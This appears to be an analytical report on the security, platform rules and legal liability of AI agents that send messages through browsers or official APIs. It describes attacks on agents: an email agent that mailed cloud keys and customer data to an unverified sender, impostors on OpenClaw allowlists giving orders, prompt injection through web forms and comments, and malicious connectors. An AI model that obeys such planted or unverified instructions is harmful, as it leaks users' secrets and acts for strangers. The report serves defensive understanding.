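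| A timesheet program asks for access to the Google account | Investigated and refused | Investigated and refused |

The request from "Dan" came from an outside Gmail address. The agent searched the mailbox and replied with cloud access keys, database passwords and server login details. The export contained contact and contract data for 247 business customers. Neither email needed hidden text or formatting tricks. Varonis calls this "agent phishing" to distinguish it from prompt injection, because such a request reads like normal business and succeeds when the agent fails to check who sent it.

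An agent that answers email has to read and send it, and those two permissions are enough for it to find a password and mail it to a stranger. A narrower scope would therefore not have prevented these leaks without also stopping the agent from doing its job. Google's interface worked correctly throughout. Revoking the agent's access afterwards would have stopped further emails, but the company would still have had to replace every leaked key at the service that issued it.

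Varonis' agent refused to approve the timesheet program, in contrast to the approvals in Hossen's experiment. It extracted the address where Google would have sent the user after approval, visited it and judged the site suspicious. Hossen's planted note may have been more persuasive because it presented approval as a step towards finishing the user's own task, but the two tests also used different models and pages. Neither result establishes how agents normally behave on consent pages.

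Varonis writes that the strict instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates", but it reports only outcomes, not success rates. The instructions changed the result in one of the four scenarios, and did not prevent either of the leaks. Its other proposals rely less on the model. One is to block email to addresses the agent has never corresponded with, or to have a person approve the first message, which would have stopped both leaks. An attacker might get around a simple version by first sending a harmless message that gets a reply, so the person approving the first contact would need to check the address carefully. Varonis also suggests limiting the data an agent can open according to who triggered the task, so that an email from outside the company could not trigger a search of the company's customer database.

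### Taking orders from the wrong sender

An agent connected to a chat service needs a rule about whose messages to treat as instructions. OpenClaw strictly enforces an allowlist called `allowFrom`, but in several of its chat integrations, the software could add the wrong person to the list.

VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* explains the mistake, which affected Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. In Slack, for example, an attack could go like this:

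1. The owner enters "Ana" in the allowlist.
2. Another member of the workspace changes their own display name to "Ana".
3. OpenClaw restarts, looks up the name, finds the impostor's account and stores that account's permanent ID as approved.
4. The agent accepts the impostor's messages as orders.

The later checks could work perfectly because they compared each sender with a permanent ID, but it was the wrong ID. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed a similar fault in the Telegram integration, which had matched usernames that people can change or reuse. But each integration had its own allowlist code, so the fix did not apply to the others.

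OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), a public security advisory, rates the Slack flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity and lists 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) lists 2026.5.7 as the version that fixed the Discord flaw. The attacks worked only against OpenClaw users whose configuration identified people by name, and the attacker needed an account on the chat service. Owners can avoid the problem by entering permanent IDs instead of names. OpenClaw still offers matching by name for several services, under a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`.

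The impostor could use whatever tools the agent had, which might include files, commands and a logged-in browser, without ever possessing the Slack token or changing its scopes. A Slack credential's narrow scopes are therefore a poor guide to what someone can do by giving the agent orders through Slack. Any reply would come from the agent's account, as usual. To cut off the impostor, the owner had to update the software and also check the list for IDs that did not belong there.

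Permanent IDs don't help if an attacker can forge the message that carries them. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes a flaw in one way of receiving Telegram messages. If the owner had not set a secret for that connection and an attacker could reach it over the network, OpenClaw could accept forged messages with any sender ID the attacker chose. The list also includes a Slack flaw that let anyone who could message the bot run privileged commands when its direct messages were open to all.

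Even a correct allowlist gives everyone on it the same power. OpenClaw warns that if several people can message one agent with tools, each of them can direct it to use the same permissions. People who call on Anthropic's Claude Tag agent in Slack also share its access. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* explains that the agent uses credentials an administrator has set for the workspace or a private channel, not those of the person who tags it. Its actions therefore appear under its own identity instead of the user's. This design also brings back Hardy's problem, since a person without access to a document might be able to get its contents through an agent that has access. The administrator can reduce that risk by giving each private channel only the access that all its members should share.

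### Stolen tokens and altered connectors

Klue, a market-intelligence company, held OAuth tokens that connected its software to its customers' sales systems. In June 2026, attackers stole tokens and used them to copy customers' data. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* reports nearly 1,000 data requests within 15 minutes and more than six hours of continuous theft in some networks. The security companies Huntress, Tanium and Recorded Future were among those that lost data. The attackers obtained business contacts, quotes, emails and sales messages, but no corporate passwords or payment information.

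Klue detected the intrusion on June 12, disabled the stolen tokens and suspended its connections to other services, including Slack and Google Drive. It first told customers privately, then described the breach publicly a week later (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). Because the access depended on tokens, Klue could end it centrally without logging anyone out of Salesforce. The tokens also made the theft efficient, because one company stored tokens that gave access to many other companies' data.

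In an earlier case similar to Klue's, in August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They used other Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google's threat researchers found that the thieves searched the copied Salesforce data for passwords and cloud keys, which could give access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, after about ten days of theft.

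The reported harm in both thefts was copied data, not messages sent in someone else's name. Neither theft required a model to make a mistake, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

A user can also hand over a token by approving the wrong program. In October 2025, the security company Datadog described CoPhish, an attack that used Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building chat agents. The attacker built an agent hosted at a genuine Microsoft web address and gave it a login button that led to a consent page for the attacker's application. If the victim approved, the agent passed the resulting token to the attacker. Depending on the permissions requested, the attacker might then be able to read the victim's email and send messages from the victim's address. To end the access, the victim or an administrator had to withdraw the approval and revoke the application's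 tokens.

The connector may be malicious, as lotusbail was. Koi Security, which found lotusbail, had earlier exposed postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Its first fifteen versions worked normally. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the package's author. The emails still went out under the user's name and reached the right people, so users saw nothing unusual.

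Comparing postmark-mcp with lotusbail supports the case for narrow interfaces. A line of code in postmark-mcp copied outgoing email, which could include password resets and invoices, while lotusbail took incoming messages, contacts and lasting access to the victim's WhatsApp account. Still, postmark-mcp could have done more harm, because a connector must hold the Postmark credential to work. Removing the package stopped the copying, but users also had reason to replace the credential and any secrets in emails already sent.

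### Connectors that run on browser tokens

Some connectors look official to the agent but use a login copied from a browser. Slack's web client identifies the user with a token that begins `xoxc` and a cookie whose value begins `xoxd`. The open-source connector slack-mcp-server accepts this pair in place of Slack's official tokens. The user copies both values from the browser's developer tools into the connector's settings. Unofficial LinkedIn connectors have similarly used that site's session cookie, `li_at`.

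Connecting an agent through a logged-in browser is attractive because the user does not have to register an app, choose scopes or ask a workspace administrator for permission. The model gets tools for reading a channel or sending a message, just as it would from an official connector. But because the agent uses the user's session instead of a credential issued to a program, the service lets it do whatever the user may do and records the user as the author.

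An agent that can act only through the connector's tools is limited to the actions that the connector offers and the Slack session allows. A thief who copies the session values can do everything the session allows. In slack-mcp-server, for example, sending messages is off by default, and the owner can turn it on for chosen channels only. This setting is a hard limit on the agent but doesn't restrict the thief. With an official token, Slack enforces the scope on its own servers, so the same limit applies to the agent and to anyone who steals the token.

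The token and cookie are also less protected than in an ordinary browser session, because the connector may store them in a plain text settings file. Deleting the connector doesn't invalidate the copies. To do that, the user has to end the Slack session they came from, and may then have to log back in.

Such a connector has two advantages over an agent in the everyday browser. It covers only one site, so the agent can't reach Gmail or WhatsApp, and it can enforce a list of permitted recipients as easily as an official connector. For the meeting message, a connector limited to conversations with Ana, Ben and Chloe would be safer than giving the agent the whole browser, as long as nobody stole the connector's settings file.

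### The same model with a browser and with an API

The best test of the advice would give one model the same messages to send and the same hostile text to read, and change only the connection. The security tests described here don't isolate that difference. Varonis' agent had both a browser and official interfaces, and Zhao and colleagues attacked OpenClaw through its chat connections without a matching test in a browser. Gray Swan came a little closer to that test when it found Claude Fable 5.1 easier to attack when the model operated a computer through its screen. But the situations and attacks also differed between categories, so the screen may not be the cause.

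The evidence on reliability is better. In 2024, Song, Xu, Zhou and Neubig compared agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites such as a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. Agents that called the sites' APIs completed more tasks than agents that only browsed. Agents that could do either did best, with a success rate more than 20 percentage points above browsing alone. An API call specifies the action directly, whereas a browser agent has to find the right control on a changing page and may need many steps. That difference still applies to the meeting message, although the tasks were not personal messaging and the size of the gap is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's.

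The agents that scored highest in that study are a poor model for security, because they kept both kinds of access.

### Which advantages survived

Narrower reach is the best-supported advantage of official interfaces, although it depends on what the owner connects. The hostile lead in Salesforce could make Agentforce misuse customer records and Slack. If the employee had given the same job to an agent in an everyday browser, a successful injection could also have reached private email and any other account open there. AgentForger shows how an employee can lose this advantage by authorising one service after another for the same agent.

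A separate identity for the agent helps only if the product provides one and records who instructed the agent. The Agentforce message carried an agent's name but did not show who had instigated it, and the forged ChatGPT agent wrote under its victim's identity. When an agent has its own account, the company can at least remove it without interrupting a person's work.

Revocation worked quickly once Klue knew of the theft, but it did not recover the data. It would also have done little against a hostile record that the agent would read again, or an impostor on an allowlist.

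Official interfaces did not protect the models in these cases from hostile text. Agentforce followed hostile instructions submitted through a web form, and Varonis' agent followed instructions in an email. Both agents had to read those channels to be useful. API credentials are also no safer to store. When a user clicks "Allow" for a browser agent, the session stays in the browser, but a user who authorises a company like Klue must also trust that company's storage and may learn of a theft only after the data has gone.

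## Platform rules, court rulings and responsibility for what the agent sends

Users often can't follow the advice to use an API credential because the service won't issue one for the job. WhatsApp has no official API for personal accounts. LinkedIn has a messaging API but opens it only to approved partners. Slack lets any developer build an app, but many workspaces require an administrator's approval to install it. In May 2025, Slack also sharply cut how much message history commercial apps outside its marketplace could read. Official access can also cost money; WhatsApp, for example, charges for many business messages.

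A browser agent needs no such permission. As the blog Educated Guesswork points out, the user can use AI on a site whether or not its operator approves. Many operators forbid this in their terms.

### What the messaging services allow

WhatsApp's terms of service prohibit "auto-messaging" along with bulk messaging, but do not define the term. It could cover an agent sending three notes that the user dictated, even though these are very different from spam. WhatsApp enforces the rule by banning accounts, which it can do without going to court. Sending a few messages at a human pace probably carries little risk of a ban, but the user would be relying on WhatsApp not to detect the automation.

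A personal assistant can't get around this by using WhatsApp's business interface. In October 2025 WhatsApp changed the interface's terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants, and gave existing ones until January 15, 2026 to stop using it. A shop could still use a language model to answer its customers, because the AI was incidental to its business, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. Meta, which kept its own assistant on WhatsApp, argued that chatbots strained systems built for other purposes.

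Competition authorities suspected that Meta was shutting out rivals. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta that month to suspend the new terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to impose interim measures too. In March Meta offered to admit rival assistants in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. These proceedings concern companies that offer assistants to the public, so they would not lift the ban on auto-messaging for someone who runs OpenClaw on a personal account.

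LinkedIn's User Agreement is more explicit than WhatsApp's terms. It prohibits sending messages with bots or other unauthorised automated methods, and its rules against automation software also cover browser extensions. LinkedIn has also enforced its agreement in court. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes its dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. An appeals court held that collecting this data did not break the federal anti-hacking law. But a lower court then found that hiQ had breached the User Agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

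Slack's acceptable use policy bars access by means other than its "publicly supported interfaces". An agent that clicks through Slack's web page is arguably using one, but it is much harder to argue that a connector running on a token copied from the browser is. In a company workspace, Slack's customer is the employer, so an employee may also need the employer's permission.

Telegram is the most permissive of the four. Anyone may write a program that operates a personal account through its API, although Telegram monitors accounts that log in through unofficial programs and bans those that send spam. Its API terms forbid programs from acting for a user without the user's knowledge and consent. An agent that announces the meeting at the user's request complies with that rule, but a hijacked one does not.

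### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading court case on browser agents in logged-in accounts concerns shopping. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to give Comet's agent a distinctive user-agent string, the label a browser uses to identify itself to websites. Amazon could have used one to block the agent. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* of October 31, 2025, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

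Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It complained of risks to customers' data as well as the alleged concealment. According to CX Dive, it sought damages and an injunction.

Perplexity replied that the agent stands in for the user. "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you," it wrote in a post that the website Sneos (2025) reproduced, and it said the agent visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. It also compared using an agent to hiring an employee. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* reports that Amazon instead drew a comparison with food delivery apps, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

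Both comparisons are incomplete. A delivery app normally places orders through its own arrangements with a restaurant, while Comet works inside the customer's existing account. An employee sent to a shop is unlikely to hand over the employer's passwords because of a note on a shelf, but researchers showed in August 2025 that a Reddit comment could make Comet give away a sign-in code.

The district court first sided with Amazon. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The customers had given permission, but on this view they could not authorise an agent that Amazon had refused. eWeek's *Amazon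 Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Perplexity also had to destroy the data it had obtained this way.

The order never took full effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused it on March 17, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and vacated it on August 4. To succeed under the federal statute, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains why the claim failed at the word "accessed". The court looked at what each computer did:

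1. The user gives Comet a task, and the browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon.
2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers return instructions for navigating the page.
4. The user's browser carries them out on Amazon's site.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The judges regarded the agent as a tool, so they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with its help. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason. The court also applied the principle that doubts about a criminal statute count in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to criminal liability.

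An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to the subject of messages. The same court held a company liable for causing promotional messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The court assumed without much analysis that Power Ventures itself had accessed Facebook's servers. The August ruling distinguished that case but did not overturn it. An agent that sends WhatsApp messages from the user's own browser, such as Claude in Chrome, resembles Comet. An agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers, as OpenAI's Operator did, is closer to Power Ventures, and Ropes & Gray expect such a design could lead to a different result.

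The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. In a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they declined to address whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm). In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported on September 21 that Amazon now accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling decided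 only whether to keep the injunction, so the case itself is still undecided. That ruling depended on evidence about how Comet and Perplexity's servers work, so new evidence could change the outcome.

Amazon had meanwhile started to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store received a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, although Amazon had evidently found a way to recognise it. A service can still use technical blocks and contract terms against an agent where it cannot rely on hacking law, and both affect the user directly.

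### Security, control and choice

Amazon's concern about security is reasonable, since one of Zenity's attacks on Atlas ended with an order on Amazon's site. A service cannot apply stricter checks to agents it cannot identify, and it has to deal with the affected customers after an attack. WhatsApp has another reason to restrict automation, since the people who receive unwanted messages did not choose the sender's software.

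But the same rules protect the platforms' own products. When the dispute began, Amazon was developing a shopping agent called "Buy For Me" in addition to Rufus (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing people advertisements. Amazon's complaint that Muse bypasses the personalisation of its pages concerns how Amazon sells, and a customer might see the bypass as an advantage. The European proceedings over WhatsApp arose from a similar suspicion that its rules protect Meta AI.

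The Ninth Circuit gave weight to users' interests. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had supported Perplexity's reading of the statute. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also supported it, in a separate brief opposing a broad anti-hacking law. Their argument is stronger as an objection to treating a person as a hacker for using an agent in their own account than as a defense of hiding the agent.

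Whether an agent must identify itself is a separate question from whether a service must admit it, though the parties in this case had reason to treat the two as one. If agents had to identify themselves and services had to admit those that behaved well, both sides could get much of what they want. At present, a service can block an agent because it identifies itself, so its maker may lose access that competitors keep by not identifying their agents.

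### Who answers for a message

If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also the obvious person to hold responsible. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked how the ruling affects Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them.

Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf in the browser, including sending messages and making purchases, and for respecting websites' restrictions on automated access. In the meeting example, the user would bear the risk that WhatsApp treats the three notes as auto-messaging, even though Anthropic supplies the tool that sends them.

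Such terms allocate responsibility between Anthropic and its customer, but they do not bind Ben, who never agreed to them. If the agent sent him something defamatory, his first claim would be against the user, and a court would have to decide whether the vendor shared the blame. The agent can't be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. Air Canada ran that chatbot for its business, so the case is only a rough guide to how a court would treat a private user with a personal agent.

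A message can also create a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If the user's agent accepts a supplier's price on Slack, the user may have to pay it.

Responsibility is less clear when someone has hijacked the agent. The attacker is at fault but may be impossible to find. The user did not intend the message, which matters for anti-hacking law and many other claims, though not necessarily for negligence. A court might ask whether the user ignored the vendor's warnings, for instance by leaving the agent unattended in a browser logged in to many accounts. Few cases deal with responsibility for AI agents, as the Ninth Circuit noted.

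### When the user denies sending something

Suppose Ben receives an insult on WhatsApp and the user denies writing it. The user and the agent share one browser session. The table lists the records that might help show which of them wrote the message.

| Record | What it can help to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The service's log | Which linked device or session sent the message, when, and from which network address | Whether the user, an agent or malware was operating the browser |
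| Ben's copy of the chat | The exact words, which WhatsApp's servers cannot read | Who composed them |
| Browser history | In Chrome, that Google's own agent opened a page in the background | What the agent typed there |
| The agent's session history | That the model gave the command to type those words | Whose instructions it was following, unless the history includes what it had read |
| The model company's records | The same, from a party with less reason to alter them | Anything the company did not record or has deleted |

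The service's log can't show whether the user or the agent wrote a message. But the message came from the user's device, and perhaps from their home, so a user who denies writing it has to offer another explanation. Someone who did write an insult could also blame the agent. Because the agent's design makes it indistinguishable from the user, both honest and dishonest denials are less convincing.

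The agent's own history is usually the best place to look for evidence of what it did. Anthropic saves side-panel sessions of Claude in Chrome to the user's history, and when Claude screens its own actions, Anthropic can keep the screenshot used in the check. Comet's screenshots and instructions pass through Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity may hold evidence that Amazon does not. OpenClaw's records are on the user's own computer, so an opponent will point out that the user could have edited them.

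Even a complete history may show only that the agent sent the insult. To show that a stranger caused it, the user needs the planted text as the agent read it, but whoever planted it can delete the comment or message afterwards. Saving the session and the suspicious page before closing anything would therefore help. A separate browser profile with its own entry in WhatsApp's device list would also help, because the log would then point to the agent's profile, although this would not be conclusive, since the user can type there too.

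### Telling recipients that an AI wrote to them

The law rarely requires the user to tell Ana, Ben and Chloe that an AI composed the note about the meeting, though they might reasonably want to know. The closest general rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from August 2, 2026. Its first paragraph requires the company that supplies an AI system, not the user, to design any system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

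It is debatable whether an agent "interacts directly" with Ana when it delivers one announcement the user dictated. The case for disclosure is stronger if Ana replies that four o'clock is too late and the agent negotiates a new time without consulting the user, because she would then be talking to an AI while believing it was a colleague.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a grace period, for this duty only, for systems already on the market. A mark in a short WhatsApp message would be hard to preserve, and Ana would not see it. The article also requires "deployers", those who use AI, to disclose that text is AI-generated, but only if it is published to inform the public about matters of public interest. The Act's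 definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. An account that its owner also uses every day would usually fall outside this definition. Sharing an account with an agent therefore makes it hard to prove who wrote a message, and may also mean that the law doesn't require the agent to be disclosed.
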